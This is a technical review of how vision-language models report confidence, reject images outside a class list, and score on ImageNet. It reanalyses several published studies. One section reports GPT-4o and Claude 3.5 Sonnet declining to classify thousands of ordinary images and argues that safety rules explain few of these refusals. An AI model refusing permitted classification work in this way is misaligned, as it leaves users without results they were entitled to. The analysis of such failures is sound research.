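$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\bigl[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\bigr]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

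A threshold between the two scores accepts a share $a$ of the in-list images and a share $b$ of the outliers, so $a$ is the TPR and $b$ is the FPR. A threshold low enough to accept any more images accepts all of them. If $a$ is at least 95%, the FPR at 95% TPR is $b$. If $a$ is lower, the threshold has to drop to the low score to reach 95% TPR, and the FPR is then 100% however small $b$ is.

InternVL2-76B barely reached the 95% target. On the 5% sample, it gave usable replies for 385 in-list images and 3,671 outliers, and it assigned 1,632 of the outliers (44.46%) to a listed class. Its AUROC was 75.30%. Solving the formula for $a$ gives 95.06%, or 366 of the 385 in-list images, which is the minimum needed to reach 95%. Kim and colleagues report an FPR of 44.46% for this sample, but they would have reported 100% if the model had rejected one more in-list image.

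The FPR hardly depends on the share of in-list images required to pass, which is another sign that the scores are two-valued. When Kim and colleagues lowered this share to 90%, the FPR stayed at 44.46% for InternVL2-76B and 73.12% for InternVL2-26B, and fell from 19.34% to 15.62% for GPT-4o.

### How many outliers the models really accepted

For the larger 25% sample, the published tables do not list $a$ and $b$, but the calibration error makes it possible to calculate them. Let $A$ be the accuracy on in-list images. Among those with the high score, the confidence is 100% and the accuracy is $A/a$. This group is a share $a$ of the total, so it contributes $a-A$ to the ECE. The images with the low score are those the model rejected. None of them got the right label and their confidence in a listed class is practically zero, so they contribute nothing. Therefore

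$$\text{ECE}=a-A.$$

The 5% sample allows a check, because $a$, the share of in-list images accepted, can also be calculated from the AUROC. For InternVL2-76B, the formula predicts an ECE of 95.06 − 89.09 = 5.97%. InternVL2-26B accepted 306 of 308 in-list images, which predicts 99.35 − 91.23 = 8.12%. Both match the published figures. The formulas fail for GPT-4o, as expected, because it wrote more intermediate figures. The two ways of calculating $a$ give 95.8% and 92.9%.

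The acceptance rates in the next table are calculated from the published accuracy, ECE and AUROC. Kim and colleagues do not report them for these samples. All figures are percentages.

| List | Model | In-list images accepted | Outliers accepted | Published FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 classes | InternVL2-26B | 99.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 200 classes | InternVL2-76B | 93.8 | 45.5 | 100 |
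| 200 classes | GLM-4v | 72.7 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 200 classes | LLaVA-v1.6 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | InternVL2-26B | 98.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | InternVL2-76B | 93.3 | 4.7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | LLaVA-v1.6 | 89.1 | 1.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | GLM-4v | 36.6 | 1.0 | 100 |

The calculated rates for InternVL2-26B agree with its published FPR on both lists. The rates for GLM-4v and LLaVA-v1.6 are less certain because an FPR of 100% can't be used to check them. They depend on the assumption that these models' scores are as extreme as those of the InternVL2 models.

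On 200 classes, InternVL2-76B accepted a little under half of the outliers. GLM-4v accepted about one in six, close to GPT-4o's 16% on the smaller sample, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the in-list images. LLaVA-v1.6 accepted about 7% of both outliers and in-list images, so its answers were almost no help in telling them apart.

On CIFAR-10, the two InternVL2 models accepted almost the same share of outliers, yet one has a published FPR of 4.8% and the other 100%. FPR can even fall when a model accepts more outliers. Kim and colleagues also scored the models on the 5,707 images of the 200-class test for which all seven gave usable replies. On those images, InternVL2-76B's FPR was 50.4%, about half its main result, because it accepted 96.4% of in-list images and so met the target. By the same calculation, the share of outliers it accepted rose from 45.5% to 50.4%.

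A few intermediate scores are enough to avoid the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC was 73.7%, almost the same as InternVL2-76B's 74.1%, and the formulas suggest that it accepted a similar share of in-list images, about 93%. If it had given only two distinct scores, its FPR would have been 100%. Its published FPR is 49%, evidently because some of its scores lay between the extremes and the threshold could be set at one of them. The large gap between the two models' FPRs is therefore weak evidence of any difference in how well they recognize outliers.

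To accept 95% of in-list images with InternVL2-76B, a user could accept all the high scorers and a random fifth of the low scorers. By the calculated rates, this would admit about 56% of outliers. The same method would admit about 85% with GLM-4v, because so many in-list images have the low score. It would usually make more sense to use the model's yes or no directly and report the acceptance rates for both in-list images and outliers.

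### A low calibration error beside many false acceptances

Kim and colleagues found relatively low calibration errors despite the extreme scores. Their results for in-list images on the 200 classes are below, with accuracy and ECE in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 87.4 | 2.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 2.4 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.8 | 3.1 | 30.7 |
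| GLM-4v | 69.4 | 3.2 | 87.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 887.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.3 | 5.5 | 75.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1 | 7.2 | 78.1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.2 | 9.0 | 93.0 |

LLaVA-v1.6 correctly named one in forty in-list images, yet had a lower calibration error (ECE) than InternVL2-76B. With two-valued scores, the ECE is $a-A$, the share of in-list images that the model assigned to the wrong listed class. Rejecting an in-list image does not add to this error, because it counts as zero confidence in a wrong label. A model that rejected every image would therefore have an ECE of zero. GLM-4v came close to this on CIFAR-10, with the lowest ECE of any model, 0.6%, and an accuracy of 36%.

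The result would be very different if confidence in the rejection option also counted. LLaVA-v1.6 would then have been almost fully confident in answers that were nearly all wrong, giving it an ECE of about 98%.

The ECE covers only in-list images, so InternVL2-76B's ECE would be the same whether it accepted every outlier or none. On the 5% sample, the model assigned 1,998 images to a listed class, nearly always with a score close to 100%, but only 343 of those labels (17%) were correct. Most users would see a higher share of correct labels, because the sample has more than nine outliers for every in-list image. Even with equal numbers of each, though, only 64% of the labels would be correct. Some images counted as outliers do show a listed class, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

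AURC is more informative about in-list images, because it also depends on whether errors get lower scores than correct answers. Kim and colleagues note that InternVL2-76B is almost as accurate as GPT-4o but has a much worse AURC, and conclude that it assigns high confidence to its mistakes. The difference in accuracy explains almost none of this gap. If each model had ranked all its errors last, AURC would have been about 5 for GPT-4o and about 7 for InternVL2-76B, but the actual values were 18.6 and 75.3. A score that takes only two values cannot rank errors below correct answers when both get the higher value.

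Despite GPT-4o's lead over OpenCLIP in AURC, its written scores were only about as good at picking out its errors as OpenCLIP's computed scores were at picking out OpenCLIP's. OpenCLIP's best possible AURC is about 8, so its excess over the best is 14, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. On the images that GPT-4o answered properly, OpenCLIP's AURC improves to 19.8.

### How much the softmax contributes

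Some of the bunching comes from the scoring formula. If a listed class and the rejection option have the two highest figures, and the listed class leads by $d$ points, the membership score with a temperature of 1 is roughly

$$S\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

With two options, the softmax gives the higher-scoring one 0.73 if it leads by one point, 0.993 if it leads by five and 0.99995 if it leads by ten. When GPT-4o rejected the photograph of a centipede, it gave the rejection option 80 and its highest-scoring listed class, "snail", 45. The softmax turns these figures into a membership score of about $6\times10^{-16}$, although the figures themselves suggest a preference for rejection with real doubt.

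When only two classes compete, the formula keeps images in the right order, so in exact arithmetic it would not affect the AUROC. But computers round, so any lead above about 17 points in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 points in 64-bit arithmetic, becomes a score of exactly 1. In either case, an image with a lead of 40 would tie with one that has a lead of 99.

When several listed classes compete, the scores can even rank pictures in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives "toy poodle" and "standard poodle" 90 each and the rejection option 0. The picture almost certainly shows a listed class, but the two breeds split the total, so the score is 0.5. A picture with 30 for "leopard" and 20 for the rejection option scores 0.99995. Adding up the shares of all the listed classes, as the CLIP method NegLabel does, would avoid this.

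The strength of the effect depends on the temperature. Neither the paper nor Kim and colleagues' ICLR slides state the temperature, but the published results narrow it down. With a temperature of 100, no score could exceed 1.4%, and GPT-4o's calibration error would be at least 88% instead of the published 2.4%. With a temperature of 10, a written score of 100 with zeros everywhere else would become 99.1%, and InternVL2-76B's calibration error on the 5% sample would be 5.1% instead of the published 5.97%. The temperature was therefore probably 1, and certainly well below 10.

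A gentler formula might not help the open models much, because their written figures were already extreme. In the four InternVL2-26B answers that Kim and colleagues print, the chosen class gets 99.99, 100, 99.99 and 99, and every other class gets 0. LLaVA-v1.6's printed answers are similar. A gentler formula could help GPT-4o more, since it spread its figures over several classes in at least some replies. Kim and colleagues have released the models' replies, so anyone can rescore them, for example by subtracting the figure for the rejection option from the highest figure for a listed class.

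### A single figure for a single answer

Most other studies of written confidence ask the model only how confident it is in the answer it gave, and apply no softmax. The figures still cluster, but mainly at the top of the scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested text models, including GPT-3.5, and found that they mostly wrote multiples of 5 between 80 and 100. The paper suggests that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. If a model has the same habit in the 200-class test, the smallest possible lead is five points, which the softmax already turns into 0.993.

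In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found the same pattern in newer text models. When Qwen3-32B judged whether sentences were positive or negative, it wrote only eight different scores over the whole test, and more than half of them were 95. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but reaching 98% would mean rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. This is a milder version of the problem with InternVL2-76B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores bunched in a similar way.

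Merdjanovska and colleagues also showed that bunching can distort comparisons between methods. They compared five ways of estimating confidence by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. One method, which asks the model four times and counts how often the answer repeats, ranked first when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds but last when they drew steps, which reflect the choices a user has. Counting ties as half in the AUROC has the same effect as the straight lines. It credits a two-valued score with intermediate thresholds that a user could reach only by accepting some images at random.

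The earliest tests with images were small. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision questions about 39 photographs (*Overconfidence is Key*, 2024). They used private photographs taken in Japan, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and chose hard questions, such as how many objects were in a crowded scene or where a photograph was taken. The models had to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer.

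GPT-4V counted one octopus in an image of five, and Gemini Pro Vision counted two, both with 100% confidence. For a flock of birds too large to count, GPT-4V gave no number and wrote 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 with 80% confidence. The researchers also asked for ranges that should contain the right answer 95% of the time. For a photograph of 23 lanterns, GPT-4V gave 12 to 22 and Gemini Pro Vision gave 15 to 19.

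Since ECE does not reveal whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced a net calibration error, which keeps the sign of each gap:

$$\text{NCE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr).$$

The groups cancel out, leaving the overall accuracy minus the average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. Both models were overconfident, GPT-4V less so. Thirty-nine questions are enough to show that overconfidence existed, but not how large it was. On this measure, the two-valued scores in the 200-class test would always be overconfident or neutral, because their net error equals the negative of the ECE.

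### Models that reason with images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They tested models on university-level questions about images (MMMU-Pro), lecture videos, factual questions and mathematics with diagrams. The models reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The researchers divided the models into three groups: ordinary instruction-following models, models trained to reason in text, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can use images while reasoning.

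The table gives accuracy and ECE, in percent, on MMMU-Pro and on the mathematics test MathVision. The "implied confidence" columns are the sum of accuracy and ECE. A model's average confidence equals this sum if the model is overconfident throughout, and is lower otherwise.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | MathVision accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
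| o3 | 73.7 | 4.7 | 78 | 56.0 | 11.1 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 17.4 | 86 | 52.4 | 32.7 | 85 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 24.5 | 95 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 97 | 43.0 | 53.5 | 97 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1 | 38.7 | 94 | 34.2 | 61.7 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 39.2 | 93 | 40.8 | 58.0 | 99 |

Average confidence fell substantially for o3 on MathVision, the harder test, but the other models seem to have written much the same figures on both tests. GPT-4.1's average confidence apparently stayed around 97%, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision.

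Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. They may be right, but their evidence comes from two models made by one company, which they acknowledge has not published how it built them. The two models also had different results. On MathVision, o4-mini's ECE was three times o3's, although their accuracy was similar. Something else in o3's training could account for its results.

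The researchers also used the IsoBench benchmark to give the models the same problems once as pictures and once as text. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE was 35.3% with pictures and 0.8% with text, and GPT-4.1's was 11.1% and 0.7%. The text versions were easy for the models, and a model that always writes a confidence score near 100 is well calibrated when it is nearly always right, so the lower ECE need not mean that the models judge their own answers better in text. In a separate test that put the whole question inside the image, accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini.

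### Prompts and training for better figures

Xuan and colleagues tried to improve the written scores with a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in that description. It then solves the task and gives a final confidence that takes the first one into account. On IsoBench, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 43.1% to 36.5% and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. The 7B model's ECE fell from 46.7% to 42.4%.

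About half of the larger model's improvement came from getting more answers right. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by only about three points, to roughly 94%. Asking the model in a second message how confident it was in its answer lowered the ECE less than half as much, to 40.2%, and accuracy fell slightly. With either prompt, the model's written confidence was still far from its actual accuracy.

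Training can change the figures more directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, taught models to write lower figures when an object is hard to see. They started with images that already had questions and answers, and used two other programs to find the object in question and trace its outline. They then added random noise inside the outline and left the rest of the picture clear. The noise grew in steps as the target confidence $c$ fell:

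$$T_c=T_{\max}\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right),$$

where $T_c$ is the number of steps and $T_{\max}$ the maximum. With a target of 100 the object stays untouched, and with a target of 0 it gets the most noise.

The models first learned to reproduce the target score for each picture, then, in a second round, to favour that score over its opposite, such as 90 over 10 when the target was 90. Zhao and colleagues worded the question as a judgment of another model's answer, because models asked about their own answers tended to give inflated scores.

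Four models were tested on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image. On its hardest version, which asks about objects a model is likely to imagine, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 18.5% to 12.9% for InternVL2-8B and from 37.9% to 24.0% for Phi-3.5-vision. Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 47.7% to 39.5%, which still leaves its written scores nearly useless at face value. Spreading the noise over the whole image did not improve calibration, and neither did training on the original pictures.

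Asking a model whether an absent object is present is a little like showing it an outlier with only one name on the list, so these results have some bearing on false acceptances. The training signal is less relevant. Training with noise makes a model less confident about objects it cannot see clearly, but the caracal in the 200-class test was clearly visible. The model had to judge whether any name on the list fitted, and degrading the picture does not train it to do that.

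*VL-Calibration* (2026) separates the two sources of doubt. It trains a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then to reason about the question and rate its confidence in the reasoning. The final figure is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}},$$

which stays closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does. A confidence of 0.9 in the reasoning and 0.3 in the description gives 0.45, where the average would be 0.6. A model that has misread a picture should therefore not end up sure of its answer just because the reasoning went smoothly.

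*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training lowered the ECE, but the written confidence remained poorly tied to the reasoning behind the answer, both when the models judged their own reasoning and when they compared examples supplied to them. The link was weakest for the visual part of the reasoning. A model can thus learn to write confidence scores that are right on average without getting much better at detecting when it has misread a particular image.

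## Refusals, format errors and answers outside the list

The confidence figures discussed so far come from replies that a program could read. Many replies in the 200-class test were unusable, and researchers have to decide how to score refusals and answers outside the list.

Even when a model replies with a class name, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether it matches the correct one. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as correct if it contained the right class name. That rule wrongly accepts "snow leopard" for a picture of a leopard. An exact-match rule avoids this mistake but rejects "crampfish" for an electric ray, although both names mean the same fish. When Zhang, Unell and colleagues accepted synonyms, the ImageNet accuracy of the ten models they tested rose by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

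### How replies failed in the 200-class test

Kim and colleagues sorted the failures into six types. If a reply left out some of the 201 confidence figures, they filled the gaps with zeros and kept it. They discarded replies with any of the remaining five types of failure. The table gives the counts for 23,031 images, with "other" covering replies in the wrong format and replies that listed a class twice.

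| Model | Usable replies | Label contradicts figures | Cannot identify image | Out-of-list answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 212 | 0 | 353 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 1,558 | 208 | 71 | 22 |
| GLM-4v | 89.0% | 775 | 1,419 | 339 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 105 | 3,225 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 28 | 2,550 | 1,940 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.6% | 6,533 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
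| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.5% | 180 | 0 | 7 | 19,017 |

Almost all of GPT-4o's failures were apologies that it could not identify the image. Kim and colleagues suggest that commercial models are more cautious, and that safety rules account for some of the refusals. For example, GPT-4o and Claude both declined to classify a photograph of an Uzi, while the open models answered such queries. But all the inappropriate pictures the researchers found came from SSB-Hard, and they report that failures of each type occurred across all the datasets. So safety rules are unlikely to explain most of the 3,225 refusals. The paper also describes Claude's refusals as rare except for inappropriate pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 2,550.

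Claude gave 1,940 out-of-list answers even though the prompt offered a rejection option. Kim and colleagues give "basketball player" and "birthday" as examples of this failure, without attributing them to any model. If the image is an outlier, an out-of-list answer may name it correctly, in which case discarding the answer loses a successful detection. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,940 images were outliers.

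LLaVA-v1.6's only significant failure was giving a label that was not the class with the highest confidence. In one such reply, the label was "great white shark" but "hammerhead" had a confidence of 100. These replies break the prompt's rules, but the researchers could still have calculated the membership score, which uses only the confidence figures. Keeping them would have raised the share of usable replies to nearly 100% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 92% to 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

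The breakdown omits InternVL2-26B, which failed on 37% of the images. It failed on 0.2% with CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the long list and the long reply probably caused the failures. GPT-4o's failure rate instead rose from 15% to 34% on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues infer that GPT-4o has more trouble with low-resolution pictures, which makes sense if most of its failures were again refusals.

### What the guidelines and examples fixed

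A simpler prompt would have produced many more failures. Kim and colleagues tested InternVL2-76B on 4,170 images with a prompt containing only the task and the explanation of the rejection option. They then added the other parts one at a time.

| Prompt | Missing figures | Label contradicts figures | Out-of-list answer | Class listed twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and rejection option | 886 | 193 | 201 | 0 | 1,280 |
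| + sample answer for a listed class | 731 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 849 |
| + guidelines | 493 | 10 | 128 | 0 | 631 |
| + sample answer for a rejection | 34 | 26 | 79 | 8 | 147 |

The full prompt cut failures by almost 90%, but most of the failures it removed were missing figures, which the main test would have filled with zeros anyway. Failures of the types the main test discarded fell from 394 to 113. Nearly all of that drop came from the first sample answer, which lowered the count to 118.

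The second sample answer removed 459 failures caused by missing figures and the guidelines removed 238, although Kim and colleagues single out the guidelines as especially effective against them. Answers outside the list rose from 100 to 128 when the researchers added the guidelines, which forbid such answers, though this could be chance. Showing this model the format worked better than describing it. This may not hold for other models, since InternVL2-26B failed on more than a third of the images with the full prompt.

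### Putting the missing images back

The published scores include only usable replies, so a model that declines difficult images is scored on an easier set. To see how much this helped GPT-4o, Kim and colleagues scored OpenCLIP on the 19,689 images for which GPT-4o gave usable replies. OpenCLIP's AUROC rose from 83.54% to 84.32%, which reduces GPT-4o's lead from 5.0 points to 4.2. This check cannot detect excluded images that were hard for GPT-4o but easy for OpenCLIP.

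The 5,707 images that all seven models answered were, if anything, harder. OpenCLIP scored 81.7% on them and GPT-4o 86.4%. Most of OpenCLIP's drop was on SSB-Hard, where its score fell from 78.4% to 73.0%. Perhaps the models more often failed to answer when an outlier clearly matched no listed name, which would leave a larger share of confusing outliers.

It is also possible to put the missing images back and see how much they could matter. The 5% sample contains 400 in-list images and 3,770 outliers. GPT-4o gave usable replies for 374 and 3,278 of them, and it assigned 527 of those outliers to a listed class. Counting the 492 unanswered outliers first as rejections and then as acceptances gives these limits for its rate of false acceptance:

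$$\frac{527}{3{,}770}=14.0\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{527+492}{3{,}770}=27.0\%.$$

The next table shows the results of the same calculation for the two InternVL2 models, all as percentages. In the last column, every unanswered in-list image counts as a wrong answer.

| Model | In-list images unanswered | Outliers unanswered | False acceptance, usable replies | Missing as rejections | Missing as acceptances | Accuracy, usable replies | Accuracy, all in-list images |
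|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 90.6 | 84.8 |
| InternVL2-76B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| InternVL2-26B | 23.0 | 40.7 | 73.1 | 43.4 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 70.3 |

InternVL2-26B's position changes the most. It was the most accurate model in the main results, but here it gave a usable, correct answer for only 70% of in-list images, about 15 percentage points below the other two models. If its failures count as rejections, it accepted about the same share of outliers as InternVL2-76B. The missing replies hardly affect InternVL2-76B's results.

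Even in its worst case, GPT-4o accepted fewer outliers than either InternVL2 model. Its lead over OpenCLIP is less certain. GPT-4o's AUROC on this sample was 89.9%, but it drops to roughly 88% if each unanswered image gets the score of an ordinary rejection, and to roughly 84% if each gets the score of an ordinary acceptance. (These estimates treat GPT-4o's scores as simply high or low when comparing them with the missing ones.) OpenCLIP's 83.5% comes from the larger sample, on which GPT-4o scored 1.4 points lower than here. Allowing for that difference, GPT-4o keeps its lead if the unanswered images are scored as rejections, but more or less loses it if they are scored as acceptances.

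Counting refusals as rejections seems fairer, because a refusal gives the user no label to assign to the image. The prompt also told the models to choose the rejection option when they could not classify an image. Still, a refusal is a poor substitute for choosing that option. GPT-4o was only twice as likely to leave an outlier unanswered as an in-list image, and a user would have to check the in-list images it declined.

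### One thousand names and no rejection option

In the March 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, the same version of GPT-4o almost never declined to answer. The prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet names without a rejection option, and the models had to choose the name that best described the main object, using only names from the list. Of GPT-4o's answers for the 31,250 images, 1,647 were outside the list, and about 105 of those (6.4%) were statements such as "I don't know".

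That is 0.3%, whereas GPT-4o gave no usable answer for 6.5% of in-list images in Kim and colleagues' smaller sample. Both sets consist of ImageNet photographs, so the images are unlikely to explain the difference. The form of the required answer may matter more. Kisel and colleagues asked for a name instead of 201 numbers, and they enforced the output format through OpenAI's API. The refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt may remove most of the refusals.

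Out-of-list answers were more common than abstentions. The table gives the share of out-of-list answers for images that show at least one ImageNet class, according to the researchers' relabelling, and for the 1,345 that show none. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector that rejects an image whenever the answer is off the list, calculated with the two-score formula from the previous section. All figures are percentages.

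| Model | All images | Images with a valid label | Images with no valid label | AUROC of this signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 9.9 | 24.2 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8 | 26.1 | 42.5 | 58.2 |

All four models answered outside the list more often when it contained no correct name, but an out-of-list answer is only weak evidence of an outlier. GPT-4o gave a listed name, as the prompt had told it to, for 84% of the images that had no valid label. Only 220 of its 1,647 out-of-list answers (13%) were for such images, because they are rare in ImageNet. With equal numbers of images with and without a valid label, the share would be about 77%, but a detector based on these answers would still miss most outliers.

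The images without a valid label are also unusual outliers. Each once had an ImageNet label, so many probably resemble a listed class. Models might give more out-of-list answers for pictures of something quite different.

Many of these answers give little information about the image. Kisel and colleagues found that 35% of those from GPT-4o contained only words from a class name on the list, such as a shortened version, and another 3% were names from an older version of the ImageNet list. They classed 55% as "wrong", but this group can include accurate names for things with no ImageNet class, such as "seagull" for a photograph originally labelled "breakwater".

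The answer format and the other images in a request also affected how often GPT-4o gave answers outside the list. On a sample of 625 images, it gave 23 such answers when it had to write class names and none when it had to write class numbers, but its accuracy was four points lower with numbers. Kisel and colleagues also sent GPT-4o ten images per request. When all ten images came from one class, its out-of-list answers fell from 324 to 155 out of 6,250, and its accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. The model tended to give every image in the batch the same label. They used random batches for the main results, but a user who uploads a folder of similar pictures could see this effect.

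### Mapping an answer to the nearest name

Kisel and colleagues also replaced out-of-list answers with names from the list. A text encoder turns the answer and all 1,000 class names into vectors, and the program picks the name whose vector is nearest to the answer's. This gives the model credit for slightly different wording, and it raised accuracy for every model tested. On corrected labels, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points, Qwen3-VL 3.0 and LLaVA-OneVision 10.1.

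The published success rates overstate the mapping's reliability. Kisel and colleagues report that it correctly mapped 33.6% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers, but their accuracy rule counts any answer to an image with no valid label as correct. Without the 220 answers to such images, the mapping succeeded for 334 of 1,427 answers, or 23.4%. With the same exclusion, the rates are 32.0% for Qwen3-VL, 40.4% for LLaVA-OneVision and 20.7% for InternVL3.5.

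The mapping harms outlier detection. If a model correctly answers "caracal" and the list has no caracal, the program replaces the answer with the closest name on the list, perhaps another cat, and a correct identification becomes a false acceptance. The accuracy figures do not reflect this, because any answer to an image without a valid label counts as correct. The mapping also removes the weak signal in the table above, because it puts every answer on the list. A more careful system might map an answer only when it is very close to a listed name and treat the rest as possible outliers, but Kisel and colleagues do not test one.

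With the same mapping, researchers can also ask a model for a description without showing it a list. GPT-4o did worse without the list, scoring 77.6% on corrected labels compared with 82.4% with it. InternVL3.5 also did worse. But Qwen3-VL improved from 74.4% to 76.7% and LLaVA-OneVision from 62.8% to 70.6%, so the 1,000 names seem to have hindered these two models more than they helped. The result depends heavily on the text encoder. On the original labels, the same Qwen3-VL answers scored between 57.7% and 68.7% depending on how they were mapped. The researchers chose the encoder that worked best for each model on these same images, which slightly favours the generative models.

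### Do generative models classify worse?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that generative models were much worse at classification than contrastive ones. GPT-4 Turbo identified 60.6% of ImageNet images when given the class names, compared with 74.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 79.2% for EVA-CLIP, a larger contrastive model. However, GPT-4 Turbo did better than CLIP on a set of 102 kinds of flower, scoring 79.9% compared with 76.0%.

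The result was puzzling because the open LLaVA models use CLIP itself to process images. Zhang and colleagues looked for where LLaVA-1.5-7B lost its ability to classify. Rewording the question changed its ImageNet accuracy by only about three points. Scoring every class name by its likelihood helped but did not close the gap with CLIP. Shortening the list of class names narrowed the gap. With 100 names, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46.6% and CLIP 92.7%, and with two names they scored 94.3% and 99.8%.

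The model still contained the information about the class. A linear classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's final layer reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 22.8% when the model named images without a list. Training only the small component that connects CLIP to the language model, using labelled ImageNet pictures, raised the model's accuracy to 85.7%, about the same as CLIP with a trained classifier (85.2%).

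Zhang and colleagues therefore blamed the training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 82.7% of images from classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% from classes whose names appeared fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA but −0.13 for CLIP on the same classes, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognize. After LLaVA was trained on ImageNet, its accuracy no longer correlated with frequency.

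This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more examples linking pictures to names. But part of the correlation may reflect which names the model tends to write. The scoring rule marks a model wrong for calling a rare breed "a dog", even though the answer is true. The researchers also could not test their explanation on GPT-4 Turbo, because its training data is private.

Later the same year, Liu, Xiao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024). Qwen2-VL, a newer open model with about 8 billion parameters, scored 97.4% on ImageNet, compared with 97.7% for SigLIP and 96.3% for CLIP. The scores are this high because each question offered only 26 names, the right one and 25 chosen at random, so a picture of a leopard might come with "harmonica" and "volcano" as alternatives.

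Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision the same 625 images with different lists of names to choose from. GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the list held the right name and three random ones, 90.7% when the wrong names were ones that a strong classifier often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when the list held all 1,000 names. LLaVA-OneVision scored 99.3%, 79.9% and 42.6%. A study can therefore make either model look nearly perfect by listing the right name with a few random ones.

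Liu and colleagues' results nevertheless show real progress, because they compared older and newer models on the same test. LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.3% on ImageNet and LLaVA-OneVision scored 94.0%. They attribute the improvement to better language models and more varied training data, which partly supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. The generative models still had difficulty with fine distinctions. The best of them on 200 bird species, Qwen2-VL, scored 79.5%, while SigLIP scored 93.7%.

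### How much of the gap is label error

ImageNet's labels are another reason for the low scores. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few leading classifiers made on ImageNet. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) described wrong labels, overlapping class definitions and duplicate images. For their 2026 study, the Prague researchers had annotators mark every ImageNet class visible in a picture, and accepted any of those classes as a correct answer. The relabelling corrects errors but also makes the test more lenient for the 38% of images with more than one label.

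GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, with its out-of-list answers mapped to the nearest name. SigLIP 2 gained 3.0 points, so the gap shrank from 7.7 points to 4.8. The gap is 5.0 points without the images that have no valid label, which every model gets right by definition. The four open generative models gained between 7.9 and 10.8 points. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%. It had probably learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns along with its classes, and so had less to gain.

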